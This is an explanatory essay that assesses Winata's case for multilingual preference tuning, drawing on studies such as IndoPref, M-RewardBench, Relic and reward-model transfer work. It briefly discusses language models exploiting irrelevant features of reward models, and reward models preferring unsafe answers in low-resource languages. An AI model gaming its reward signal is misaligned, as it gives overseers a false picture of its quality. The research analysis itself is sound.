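# Genta Indra Winata's argument that AI alignment must extend beyond English

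## What Winata argues, and the training method it concerns

Genta Indra Winata is an Indonesian researcher in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling human language. He works at Capital One, an American bank. In papers with many co-authors, he argues that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, has to extend beyond English. His argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and especially a stage of their training called preference tuning. In this stage, developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. They need many judgments about which answers are better, and most of those they have are about English text.

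Winata came to the subject from work on Indonesian. He took his doctorate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to his profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference recordings. He helped build IndoNLU and IndoNLG, two sets of tests for Indonesian language software, and NusaX, a resource for Indonesia's regional languages. *Our invited speakers and panelists*, a 2023 workshop page, lists all three projects and describes him as a senior research scientist at Bloomberg in New York. By 2024 he had moved to Capital One. He continued his regional work by helping to organise a January 2025 workshop on Southeast Asian language processing, according to its foreword (Wijaya, Aji and colleagues, 2025).

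### How preference tuning works

Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) surveyed the methods in use at the time in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the survey in 2025. The standard procedure starts with a model that has learned to respond fluently by imitating example answers. Developers then collect preference pairs, in which a human annotator, or sometimes another language model, has marked one of two answers to the same prompt as preferred.

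Next they fit a reward model. This is a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, higher for answers that people would like more. Nobody writes those numbers down in advance. Developers infer them from the pairs, and for that they need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

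P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The formula gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a difference of 1, and 95% for a difference of 3. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that many alignment datasets still assume this model.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its scores agree with the annotators' choices. For each pair, developers compute a penalty, the loss:

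loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected).

The loss is about 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and 1.31 when the rejected answer scores 1 point higher. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, so the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly affect the model most.

The loss is computed only on the pairs in the dataset. If they are all in English, the loss does not directly constrain the scores of Indonesian answers. Those scores depend on cross-lingual transfer, the skill that carries over from one language to another, and the loss does not measure how good that transfer is.

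In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favor answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the scoring during training and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. Developers who use DPO often still use a reward model to decide which answer in each pair is preferred.

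No speaker of the language checks the answers during this last stage, so the reward model's errors can pass into the language model. If a user asks in Indonesian for a message of condolence, one answer might be idiomatic and another might read like a literal translation from English. An Indonesian reader would pick the idiomatic one. If the reward model scores the literal one a point higher, it in effect assigns a 73% probability to the wrong choice, and training will push the language model towards literal translations. The DPO route has the same weakness. A reward model that picks the right answer in 90% of English pairs and 70% of Indonesian ones would mislabel 1,000 of every 10,000 pairs in English and 3,000 in Indonesian. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but if the reward model consistently favours English-sounding phrasing, the language model learns that preference. If developers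 then use the same reward model to evaluate the finished model, the finished model will score well despite these errors.

There is some direct evidence that the choice of reward model matters for languages other than English. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), a paper with Winata as last author, describes a reward model for 72 languages. The researchers tuned one language model twice with DPO, using a different reward model each time. Accuracy on a knowledge test in 44 languages rose from 65.0% to 66.1% with one reward model and to 68.8% with the other, but the reward model with the smaller gain led to better results on open-ended chat.

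### Resource classes

How much a reward model has to rely on transfer depends on how much data a language has. The common measure comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted languages into six classes by counting each language's labelled datasets in two large catalogues and its Wikipedia pages, a proxy for unlabelled text.

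| Class | Joshi and colleagues' name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
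| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

"Low-resource" here means classes 0 to 2, which include 2,432 languages with about 2.3 billion speakers. Indonesian, with over 200 million speakers, is in class 3 and so is not low-resource. Joshi and colleagues write that class 3 languages have a strong presence on the web, but that too little effort has gone into labelling data for them. This still fits Winata's complaint rather well, because preference pairs are labelled data. The classes date from 2020 and count datasets of every kind, so a language can rank in the middle of the scale and have almost no preference pairs that its own speakers wrote.

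It also means that findings about Indonesian come from a fairly well-resourced language. Transfer probably works worse for Zulu or Bhojpuri, but a result for Indonesian cannot establish that.

### The five claims

No single paper contains the whole argument. Put together from several, it has five steps:

1. Preference data and preference-tuning methods are mostly English.
2. Reward models therefore judge worse in other languages.
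3. Translating English data does not repair this.
4. Speakers of a language have to build its data.
5. Safe deployment in that language depends on it.

Winata is the first author of the survey. He is listed last on the two papers that contain most of the rest of the argument, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher, so a co-author may have written their wording.

These papers state outright that English dominates the field. In *IndoPref*, which presents a dataset of Indonesian preference pairs, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) write that Indonesian "remains significantly underrepresented" in preference research. Anugraha and colleagues also describe research on automatic evaluation as predominantly English. In one table of their survey, Winata and colleagues sort more than fifty tuning methods by the languages in which researchers studied them, and only four are marked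 for multilingual work. Two are general-purpose algorithms, GRPO and CPO. The others are a study of multilingual preference tuning by John Dang and colleagues and an attempt by Li and colleagues to reduce toxic output in several languages. Winata and colleagues caution that the table does not limit where a method could be applied. They are right, because the Bradley-Terry loss contains no term for language, so the gap lies in the data and the experiments.

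The same survey also lists language models. Among the fully open ones, whose developers release the training data as well, multilingual models such as Aya-101 and BLOOMZ had imitation training but no preference tuning. The only fully open model marked as having preference tuning is MPT, which is English. But several multilingual models whose makers withhold some or all of their data did get preference tuning, including Qwen, with 100 languages, and Command R, with 13. The table gives one list of languages for both kinds of training, so it doesn't show how many of Qwen's 100 languages had their own preference pairs. The description "mostly English" is therefore well supported for open research, but it is a guess about the data companies keep private.

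Newer open datasets have only partly changed the balance. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes a dataset built by more than 13,000 volunteers in 35 languages. Half of it is in English, 20% in German and 10% in Spanish, all class 5 languages, and the other 32 languages make up the remaining fifth. Community Alignment, which accompanies *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, is larger and multilingual, with 233,319 comparisons, but its roughly 15,000 participants came from five countries.

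Anugraha and colleagues also claim explicitly that reward models judge worse outside English. They give the claim its own heading, "Reward Models Struggle in Non-English Settings", and cite other groups' tests for it. The "therefore" in the second step, which attributes the problem to English-heavy preference data, is less secure. The cause they conjecture is a shortage of reasoning data in low-resource languages, not of preference pairs. *Relic* (2025), by a different group, does make the link to preference data, attributing unreliable scores in low-resource languages of India to training on high-resource languages. However, Wiyono and colleagues themselves cite the study by Dang and colleagues as showing strong cross-lingual transfer across 23 languages. If transfer is strong enough, English-heavy data need not produce bad judgments elsewhere, so much of the dispute depends on how strong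 it is and for which languages.

Wiyono and colleagues write that most multilingual preference datasets are translated from English and often lack cultural and linguistic authenticity. The text may be stiff, or the prompt may concern something an Indonesian user would never ask about. The labels are also a problem, because a translated pair keeps the verdict that somebody gave on the English version. Indonesian speakers who co-wrote *M-RewardBench* (2024), which presents a translated test for reward models, judged a sample of its items and sometimes preferred the answer that the English label had rejected.

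The claim rests on earlier research on translated text. *IndoPref* includes no experiment comparing a reward model trained on translated pairs with one trained on native-written pairs. Winata's team also used translation in *mR3*, where GPT-4.1 translated the instructions and judging criteria into the target language for two of the three training variants. The claim can reasonably be read as saying that translated data is an inadequate substitute for native-written data but still has some use as a supplement. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), a policy paper by other authors, recommends building both kinds of data.

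The fourth step, that speakers have to build the data, is partly stated and partly inferred. In their section on limitations, Wiyono and colleagues recommend "broader, more diverse, and community-driven data collection" because their own annotators were few and came from a narrow slice of the population. The stronger view, that this is a requirement, is an inference from Winata's projects, including *SEACrowd*, a collaboration to gather and standardise datasets for nearly 1,000 Southeast Asian languages. The obvious objection is cost. *Relic* describes large-scale preference collection in low-resource Indic languages as prohibitively expensive and tries a cheaper method, showing the reward model well-chosen examples from high-resource languages before it judges. For Bodo, a low-resource language of India, this improved accuracy by 12.81% over judging with no examples. An improvement of that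 size without new Bodo preference data weakens the case for a requirement, though it does not show that the resulting judgments match those of Bodo speakers.

The reconstruction goes furthest beyond the text in its treatment of safety. Winata and colleagues devote one of the survey's six research directions to "Multilingual, Multicultural, and Pluralistic Preference Tuning". They write that developers have spent heavily on making language models safe to deploy, yet the safety of multilingual models "remains underexplored". They credit Ahmadian and colleagues with pioneering work on tuning for safety and general quality at once in several languages. They also describe separate research that uses preference tuning to bring a model's reasoning in other languages closer to its reasoning in the dominant one. They recommend that researchers cover regional languages, dialects and code-switching,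 which means mixing languages within a conversation and is common wherever people are bilingual.

It is natural to infer from that passage that a model is unsafe to deploy in a language until its speakers have built preference data for it, though the passage does not state this. Developers use preference tuning to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and a reward model that misjudges Indonesian will misjudge harmful Indonesian as well. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* makes the connection explicit and recommends that governments support open evaluation sets that cover safety-relevant uses in more languages and pay for long-term annotation in endangered ones.

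## Data written and gathered by speakers: from NusaCrowd to IndoPref

Speakers of Indonesia's languages had worked together on datasets for several years before Winata's team collected preference pairs. *One Country, 700+ Languages*, a 2022 paper by Alham Fikri Aji, Winata and colleagues, described the obstacles to language technology for the country's languages and dialects. In *NusaWrites*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2023) counted only 11 local languages with a Wikipedia edition. Some of those editions contained little real writing. The one in Buginese, a language of Sulawesi, was mostly short boilerplate articles.

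### Gathering what already existed

Other datasets existed, but they were hard to find and many were poorly documented. In 2023 the NusaCrowd project brought the Indonesian ones together. The NusaCrowd paper has 48 authors, with Winata fourth, according to his page on dblp, a computer science bibliography. In 2024 many of the same people extended the approach to all of Southeast Asia.

Most contributors to *SEACrowd* were researchers and engineers based in the region. They looked for public datasets and filled in a datasheet for each, recording its languages, its licence, the source of its labels and whether anyone had checked them. The organisers verified every datasheet by hand and corrected it where necessary. For approved datasets, contributors wrote short programs that load the data in a common format. The team ended up with 498 datasheets and 399 programs, and persuaded the owners of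 three private datasets to release them. The paper lists 61 authors, with Winata among the 22 major contributors, and its acknowledgements name 23 more people who submitted datasheets or wrote code.

The collection covers 980 of the region's 1,308 languages, but over 700 of those have only one or two datasets, typically word lists or unlabelled text, and only 23 have twenty or more. Data for sentiment analysis, one of the most common tasks in the field, exists for 22 languages.

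The source of the text is a bigger problem for Winata's argument. The team reviewed 259 of the data subsets it used for testing models and judged that about 70% lacked cultural relevance, often because they were machine-translated from English. About 20% came from local news, social media and similar sources, and only the remaining 10% were designed with local culture in mind. Much of the data that speakers gather is therefore still translated, and they can only get what is missing by writing it themselves.

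*SEACrowd* also tests whether language models produce "translationese", text with the stiffness typical of translation. The researchers trained a classifier to tell translated sentences from natural ones, and it was right 79% of the time. They then ran it on answers that 18 models gave to questions in nine languages. It classed 58.57% of the output of SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model, as natural, against 16.67% for GPT-4 and 8.33% for Aya-101. Aya-101 had the best scores on the language understanding tasks, so a model can apparently do well on a benchmark and still produce translationese. But the language with the least natural output, at 8.95%, was English as used in Southeast Asia, even though models trained mostly on English should write it more naturally than Lao. The classifier may have been reacting to something other than translationese, perhaps the formal tone of chatbots, so the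 percentages are doubtful as a measure of naturalness.

### Native writing against translation

*NusaWrites*, which Winata also co-authored, is the most direct evidence from this group on whether native-written text is better. It compares three ways of building a corpus. In the first, native speakers wrote 57,409 paragraphs in ten languages, each at least 100 words long, on assigned topics from food to politics. In the second, native speakers translated Indonesian tweets and hotel reviews, producing 72,444 sentences in eleven languages. In the third, text was scraped from Wikipedia. Checkers searched the web for plagiarised paragraphs and sent faulty work back until it passed.

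These were human translations from Indonesian, a related language that nearly all the translators would have used daily. Machine translation from English, which Winata criticizes in his later papers, would presumably have done worse in the comparison. Buginese, one of the five languages, has no translated text because the team found only one eligible person willing to take part, so the comparison between writing and translating covers only Javanese, Sundanese, Madurese and Minangkabau.

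The clearest difference was in English loan words, which the researchers used as a sign of how closely a text is tied to local life. These loan words made up about 0.1% of the native-written paragraphs, about 1% of the translations, and 5 to 15% of Wikipedia in Minangkabau, Sundanese and Buginese. Words such as *indomie* (a brand of instant noodles) and *angkot* (a shared minibus) were more common in both human-made corpora than in Wikipedia. Some of the tenfold gap between writing and translation must come from the writers' instructions to use only the local language except for names. The topics also differed, since the translators had to work with whatever the tweets and reviews contained.

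Native writing had no advantage on other measures. According to the abstract, it has superior lexical diversity, meaning that it repeats words less, but the detailed results are mixed. Translated text scored slightly higher in Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese, and Wikipedia text did in Minangkabau. Several of the differences between native writing and translation were not statistically significant.

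The researchers also trained a very small language model, with about 5.5 million parameters, on each corpus and measured how well it predicted unseen text. With equal amounts of training text, the models trained on translations did slightly better than those trained on native paragraphs. Cahyawijaya and colleagues expected this, because the test text came from NusaX, which consists of social media posts and reviews, much like the material their translators had worked from. NusaX is also a translated dataset, which gave the models trained on translations a second advantage, so a fair test would have used text that speakers wrote themselves.

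Writing and translating by people both clearly beat scraping for languages with little text on the web. The evidence for writing over translating is weaker, since one large difference favors writing but is partly explained by the instructions, and several small differences favor translating. The experiment also used ordinary text rather than preference pairs, so it did not test whether a reward model would learn more from pairs written by native speakers.

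Local languages have remained harder for models than Indonesian. When the *NusaWrites* team tested the language models of 2023 on sorting native-written paragraphs by topic, the best score from prompting a model was 40 out of 100, while a simple statistical classifier reached 88. *LORAXBENCH* (2025), a set of tests in 20 Indonesian languages, found a visible gap between Indonesian and the other languages in newer models, especially for the low-resource ones. Models built for the region had no clear lead over general multilingual ones. Performance also changed with the level of politeness, for instance in *Krama*, the formal register of Javanese. A speaker would notice such differences in register at once, but a dataset translated from English can't represent them because English has no equivalent.

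### Whether crawling can replace contributors

Community work is slow, and Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) observe in *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* that enthusiasm for such projects often wanes after the early stages. They cite NusaCrowd and SEACrowd among their references for this. Winata is one of the paper's 92 authors. The paper introduces SEA-VL, a collection of images of Southeast Asian life, and compares three ways of getting them: asking people for their own photographs, filtering images from the web, and generating them with AI.

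Contributors took 85 days to supply about 10,000 photographs, of which at least 89% were culturally relevant. Filtering crawled web images took four days, and about 85% of the results were relevant. The abstract describes crawling as faster and more cost-efficient, but the main comparison is in days, not money. Crawling also produced far more images. The abstract gives a total of 1.28 million, although a later section counts only about 495,000 crawled ones. AI generation failed to produce accurate images. On a three-point scale for correctness, the best generator scored below 1.5 for food, landmarks and traditions, while real photographs scored close to 3.

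Cahyawijaya and colleagues recommend crawling for large training sets and crowdsourcing where quality matters most, such as in difficult tests. This is a concession from a group that had argued for community collection, but the crawler still depended on people. It measured how similar each web image was to a reference set of Southeast Asian images, which had to come from earlier datasets, and human judges then chose the cut-off.

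Crawling also doesn't solve the language problem. Contributors had to caption each photograph in English and in their native language. The team had planned to caption the crawled images automatically in local languages as well as English, but the quality was so poor that it used only English. Preference data is probably even harder to crawl, because the web has many photographs of food markets but few judgments about which of two chatbot answers reads better in Indonesian.

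SEA-VL was also more explicit about credit than the earlier projects. Contributors to other low-resource datasets had complained about a lack of recognition, so the team awarded points for submitting and checking images, and 200 points earned co-authorship. The points system favoured countries where the organisers expected few contributors, but far more submissions still came from Indonesia and Singapore than from Myanmar, Laos or Cambodia. A community project reaches the communities its organisers are connected to, and speakers of the languages with the least data may be the last to join.

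### How Wiyono and colleagues built IndoPref

Wiyono and colleagues say that none of the earlier Indonesian resources included human preference judgments. To build IndoPref, they assembled 522 prompts in ten categories, including creative writing, summarisation, translation, coding, mathematics and safety. Native speakers wrote many from scratch and adapted others, such as the mathematics and coding tasks, from teaching materials and websites.

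Five language models then answered each prompt: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. Seventeen native speakers, in two groups, read the answers in random order without knowing which model had written them. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and for fluency, and picked the one they liked best overall. The researchers converted these judgments into 4,099 preference pairs, out of a possible 5,220 (ten pairs for each of the 522 prompts). The paper does not state the conversion rule.

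To check the ratings, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much annotators disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers often treat 0.8 as the threshold for reliable data. IndoPref reached 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency, so the two groups disagreed about fluency only 14% as much as random ratings would have. These values are very high for judgments about text, and the scoring guide helps to explain them. In mathematics, for example, a wrong answer gets 1 or 2 for relevance and a correct one gets 3 to 5 depending on how fully it shows the steps, so personal taste has little effect on the score. IndoPref reports no alpha for the choice of an overall favourite, where taste matters most.

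Wiyono and colleagues call the dataset "fully human-authored", but only the prompts and judgments came from people. Language models wrote all the answers. If all five answers to a prompt read like translations from English, the annotators could only pick the least stiff one. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn to rank the output of five models from 2024, without any examples of how an Indonesian writer might have answered. The dataset still reflects its users' preferences better than a translated one, because people who read Indonesian every day decided which answer was better.

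The counts also appear in the abstract of the conference version by Wiyono and colleagues, published in December 2025. The agreement and accuracy figures below come from the July 2025 preprint.

### How well models predicted the judgments

The researchers showed each pair to twelve models and measured judging accuracy, the share of pairs on which a model picked the answer the annotators preferred. Random guessing would score 50%. The averages weight the ten categories equally.

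| Model | Average | Creative writing | Translation | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.34% | 81.75% | 57.97% | 71.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.42% | 81.75% | 55.07% | 65.64% |
| R3 14B | 71.93% | 80.16% | 50.43% | 64.62% |
| Skywork-v2 8B | 71.68% | 81.48% | 60.87% | 71.28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.84% | 76.72% | 54.78% | 62.05% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 68.88% | 80.69% | 48.70% | 60.00% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 63.30% | 76.46% | 48.99% | 58.46% |

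These models date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the commercial ones. Even the best disagreed with the annotators on about a quarter of the pairs. IndoPref has no matching English set, so this does not show that the models judge worse in Indonesian than in English. Some pairs may be close calls on which another group of Indonesians would also have disagreed with the annotators.

The translation results are the most worrying for anyone who wants to use these models in training. Half of the twelve models scored below chance, and the weakest, the 4-billion-parameter version of R3, picked the preferred answer only 40.58% of the time. Random guessing would very rarely score so low, so the model probably had a consistent preference that Indonesian readers did not share. Every model scored 75% or more on creative writing, which suggests that the general difficulty is not in judging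 Indonesian style.

Safety accuracy ranged from 58.46% to 71.28%, which supports Winata's concern about deployment only weakly because the sample is small. The published percentages imply that the category has only 195 pairs, the fewest of the ten, probably from about 25 prompts. The best model got 25 more pairs right than the worst, and each score has a margin of error of around seven points either way, or more because pairs from the same prompt are not independent.

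The scoring guide for safety is also unusual. For relevance, a refusal with a brief reason scores 2, while a short answer that does not explain why the question is problematic scores 3. The top score goes to a neutral reply that gives a complete reason for refusing or suggests a better alternative. This rewards tact with controversial questions, whereas developers usually use "safety" to mean refusing dangerous requests. The models were not given this guide. Under the standard judging prompt, they only had to pick the preferred response, so a model that applied a stricter standard of safety would score lower. Low accuracy here shows a mismatch with these annotators' standard, but showing that the mismatch leads to harm would take further argument.

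In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the pairs the same and translated the judging instructions from English into Indonesian. GPT-4.1's score fell from 69.84% to 63.45%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed, from 74.34% to 73.90%. Wiyono and colleagues suspect that Gemini was trained on more instructions in other languages, but they could not check this. A developer using a model like GPT-4.1 could easily avoid the drop by keeping the instructions in English, which requires no new Indonesian data.

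### What IndoPref does for the argument

Winata's own team produced the result that fits his argument least well. He and his IndoPref co-author David Anugraha had earlier helped build R3, a reward model that scores responses against written criteria and had no specific training for Indonesian. Its largest version finished 2.4 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4.1, and it beat Gemini in mathematics and summarisation. Much of the ability to judge responses evidently carries over without native-written preference data. R3's shortfall was concentrated in translation, coding and safety, where it trailed by more than six points. Coding depends little on Indonesian culture, so native speakers' data would probably fix only part of that shortfall.

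Wiyono and colleagues use IndoPref only to test models, so the benefit of training on native-written pairs is still an assumption, though a plausible one. The closest these projects come to a training comparison is in *NusaWrites*, where small language models trained on translated text did slightly better on a test that favoured translation.

The annotators are the other weak point, as Wiyono and colleagues concede. Eleven of the 17 were students, nine worked in or studied information technology, and their ages ranged from 20 to 55. People with similar backgrounds tend to agree, so the annotators' similarity may explain some of the high alpha. A farmer in Sulawesi who speaks Buginese at home and Indonesian at the market might prefer plainer answers than a computer science student does, but IndoPref can't be used to check this.

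## Other groups' tests of whether English alignment carries over

IndoPref has no matching English set, so Winata's team could not measure how much accuracy reward models lose outside English. *M-RewardBench* measures this loss by testing reward models on the same preference pairs in 23 languages. (Its co-author Gusti Winata is a different person from Genta Winata.) The researchers took RewardBench, a widely used English test, removed items that depend on English spelling, rhyme or grammar, and ran the rest through Google Translate. They then tested about two dozen models from 2024 or earlier on the resulting pairs, about 2,870 per language, which cover chat, safety and reasoning.

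### The gap on translated pairs

Every model was less accurate than on the English original, but the loss depended on the type of model. Ordinary language models prompted to compare two answers lost 3% on average and 6% at worst. Dedicated reward models and models tuned with DPO, which can double as reward models, lost more than 8% on average and over 13% at worst. Tülu 2.5 13B, a dedicated reward model, picked the right answer for 74.8% of pairs in Spanish but only 56.3% in Hindi, a class 4 language.

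Translation errors in the test cause some of this loss. When the researchers used a weaker translation program, accuracy fell by another 1 to 3 points. Google Translate also makes mistakes, which could explain a good part of the 3% average loss among the prompted language models. The researchers did not try human translations.

The ten best models lost the least accuracy on reasoning, an average of 2.3 points, compared with about 6 on safety and on ordinary chat. Nine of the ten were more accurate in Indonesian than on average across the 23 languages, and the tenth was equally accurate. This fits poorly with an argument that grew out of work on Indonesian, although a test translated from English leaves out anything an Indonesian user would ask about but an American would not.

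Average accuracy understates how much the verdicts change with the language. A model that is right on 80% of pairs in both English and Indonesian could still reverse its verdict on up to 40% of them, if its mistakes fall on different pairs. The researchers measured this consistency with Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. No model's verdicts in other languages completely matched its English ones. In Indonesian, agreement on many items ranged from negative to weak, mostly in chat, where there is often no objectively right answer. More accurate models were not always more consistent. For example, Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B but changed its verdicts more often.

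Native speakers checked a sample of the labels in three languages. Indonesian annotators agreed with the original English label on 86.7% of items at first, and on 95.3% after the researchers filtered and corrected the data. In most of the disagreements, the annotator preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels. This is reasonable for a safety test, but it means that the 95.3% figure partly reflects agreement with RewardBench's standard of refusal, which was more favorable to refusals than IndoPref's scoring guide.

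Accuracy on *M-RewardBench* tended to be higher for languages with more data. All 23 of its languages are in classes 3 to 5, apart from an unexplained second entry of 0 for Chinese, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence about low-resource languages.

### Borrowing a reward model from another language

If reward models lose only a few points outside English, developers may not need preference data in every language. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested this by training a reward model on human ratings in one language and using it to improve a language model's output in another. They tested summarisation in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and open-ended conversation in English, Spanish and Russian. In the best case, human judges preferred the improved output more than 70% of the time, where 50% would have meant no improvement.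 English was most often the best language for training the reward model.

A reward model trained on ratings in another language sometimes even beat one trained on ratings in the target language. This counts heavily against Winata's argument, because the ratings in the summarisation data were human judgments of text in each language, not translated labels. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns to favour irrelevant features, such as certain words, and that a language model writing in the same language can exploit this more easily. Their evidence for this is thin, because word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores for text in the reward model's training language and 63% for text in another language.

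Wu and colleagues also assume that a good answer in English is still good in Spanish. They think this is safe for most tasks but concede that people may judge culture-specific content differently across languages. The assumption is fairly easy to defend for summaries of news and how-to articles, but it would be harder to defend for a message of condolence.

But at the earlier stage of training, when a model imitates example answers, they found that replacing target-language examples with translated ones made the summarisation model substantially worse. To find out why, they translated the original examples into another language and back, which adds translation errors but keeps the content and style. With these examples, most of the loss disappeared, so the main problem was that the translated examples came from different kinds of articles. Winata's team objects to both stiff wording and irrelevant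 content, and this experiment suggests that content matters more.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) went further and called English a *lingua franca* for reward models. They trained some small reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs and others on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They tested both kinds on a translated RewardBench. The English-trained models scored higher in all four languages, by 3 to 4% on average according to the abstract. When Hong and colleagues used the reward models to choose training data for a larger language model, the English-trained ones did about as well as the others or better, never falling more than 1.5 points behind.

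The translated pairs were the English ones with errors added, so the originals unsurprisingly worked better. The experiment supports Winata's third claim, that translating English data doesn't solve the problem, but it doesn't show how data written by Korean speakers would have done. Wu and colleagues got a similar result from a similar comparison. Borrowing a reward model gave an average win rate of 58.8%, against 57.5% for one trained on translated ratings.

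The averages also hide a large failure in Chinese chat. The English-trained model based on Llama was right 54.7% of the time there, barely better than guessing, while the one trained on Chinese translations was right 68.7% of the time. The models based on Qwen showed a similar gap of 11 points. English training still scored higher overall in Chinese because it did much better on reasoning, by 26.7 points in the Llama version, but a developer building a Chinese chatbot would care more about the chat score.

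"Strong transfer" also overstates how well some of the existing reward models that Hong and colleagues tested work outside English. ArmoRM, then one of the best, fell from 90.4% in English to 69.6% in Chinese. Both transfer studies cover only languages in classes 4 and 5, which leaves out Indonesian, in class 3, and everything in classes 0 to 2.

### Languages with little data

*Relic* does cover such languages. Its researchers translated three English preference datasets into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four Indian languages they describe as low- or mid-resource, and corrected the translations by hand. They tested two openly available reward models. The table shows the results averaged over the three datasets and both models.

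| Language | Reward model alone | With examples chosen by *Relic*'s method |
|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Santali | 52.0% | 64.9% |
| Manipuri | 51.2% | 62.8% |
| Odia | 54.9% | 68.7% |

Without help, the reward models performed close to chance. For one harmful request in Bodo, a reward model scored the unsafe answer −2.45 and the safe answer −3.64. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a 77% probability that people would prefer the unsafe answer. The same model ranked the two answers correctly in English and Hindi.

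A separate program chooses *Relic*'s examples from related languages such as Hindi and Bengali. The 12.81% gain on Bodo is a rise from 54.61% to 67.42% on one dataset with the smaller reward model, and the gain ranged from about 6 to 15 points across all the Bodo tests. The method still needs some data in the target language, because the researchers trained the program that chooses examples on Bodo answers labelled good or bad. The results are also modest, since at 65% accuracy more than a third of the reward model's judgments are still wrong.

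Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) draw a much more sweeping conclusion in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. They put reward-model accuracy at 49 to 50% in low-resource languages and argue that preference tuning alone cannot make models safe there. They acknowledge that the figure comes mainly from one earlier study and needs replication. Elsewhere they write that it holds "regardless of model scale", which the evidence doesn't support. They also cite *M-RewardBench* for the figure, although that test provides almost no evidence about low-resource languages.

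In the earlier study, *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model, based on LLaMA2-7B, on English preference pairs and machine translations of them. It was right 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which included Hausa, Igbo and Kamba. The model was weak even in high-resource languages. But *Relic* found nearly the same thing in other languages with newer reward models, which makes the near-chance result in low-resource languages more credible.

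Shen and colleagues blame pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of ordinary text. Their reward model still could not judge pairs in the low-resource languages after training on translated ones. If they are right, preference pairs written by Hausa speakers would help little until the model had been trained on more Hausa text. This explanation challenges Winata's argument more seriously than the transfer studies do, because it implies that his team is collecting the wrong kind of data for the languages that need help most.

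However, the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. Shen and colleagues compared LLaMA2 with a version trained on additional multilingual text, after giving both the same safety training. The additional text lowered the rate of harmful answers by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed the same.

Lucas and colleagues tested 20 programs that detect harmful content and found average accuracy of 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% across 50 other English dialects. Training on dialect examples cut the overall gap to 0.2 percentage points or less. Because the programs still missed more harmful content in six of the dialects, Lucas and colleagues conclude that later training cannot fully make up for pre-training. But the later training removed almost all of the gap, which seems to support Winata's argument more than their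 own thesis. Dialects of English share most of their vocabulary and grammar, though, so the result may not carry over to Hausa.

Two more recent projects try to build better judges for many languages. In *Verifying the Subjective*, Sha and Zhu (2026) replace the vague question of which answer is better with a checklist, in which some items apply to all tasks and others to only one. The checklist resembles the written criteria in R3, the reward model that Winata and Anugraha helped build. Sha and Zhu's reward model writes a critique that follows the checklist and justifies each point. They report substantial improvements on seven kinds of open-ended task in 50 low-resource languages, especially where conventional reward models do badly. If the gains hold up, a good part of the problem lies in how developers ask reward models to judge answers.

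*MENLO*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, collected 6,423 preference pairs in 47 language varieties, with people judging how native-like the answers were. Language models without special training judged the answers less well than the human annotators did, even with detailed criteria. Further training improved the models substantially, though they still disagreed with people to some extent. This gives some support to the assumption, which IndoPref did not test, that human preference data in a language makes a reward model better at judging answers in that language.

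Regional models had no clear lead in LORAXBENCH, so building a model for a region does not seem to be enough. The benchmark tests language skills, not preference judgments, but a reward model can hardly score text accurately in a language it handles poorly.

### Harmful answers by language

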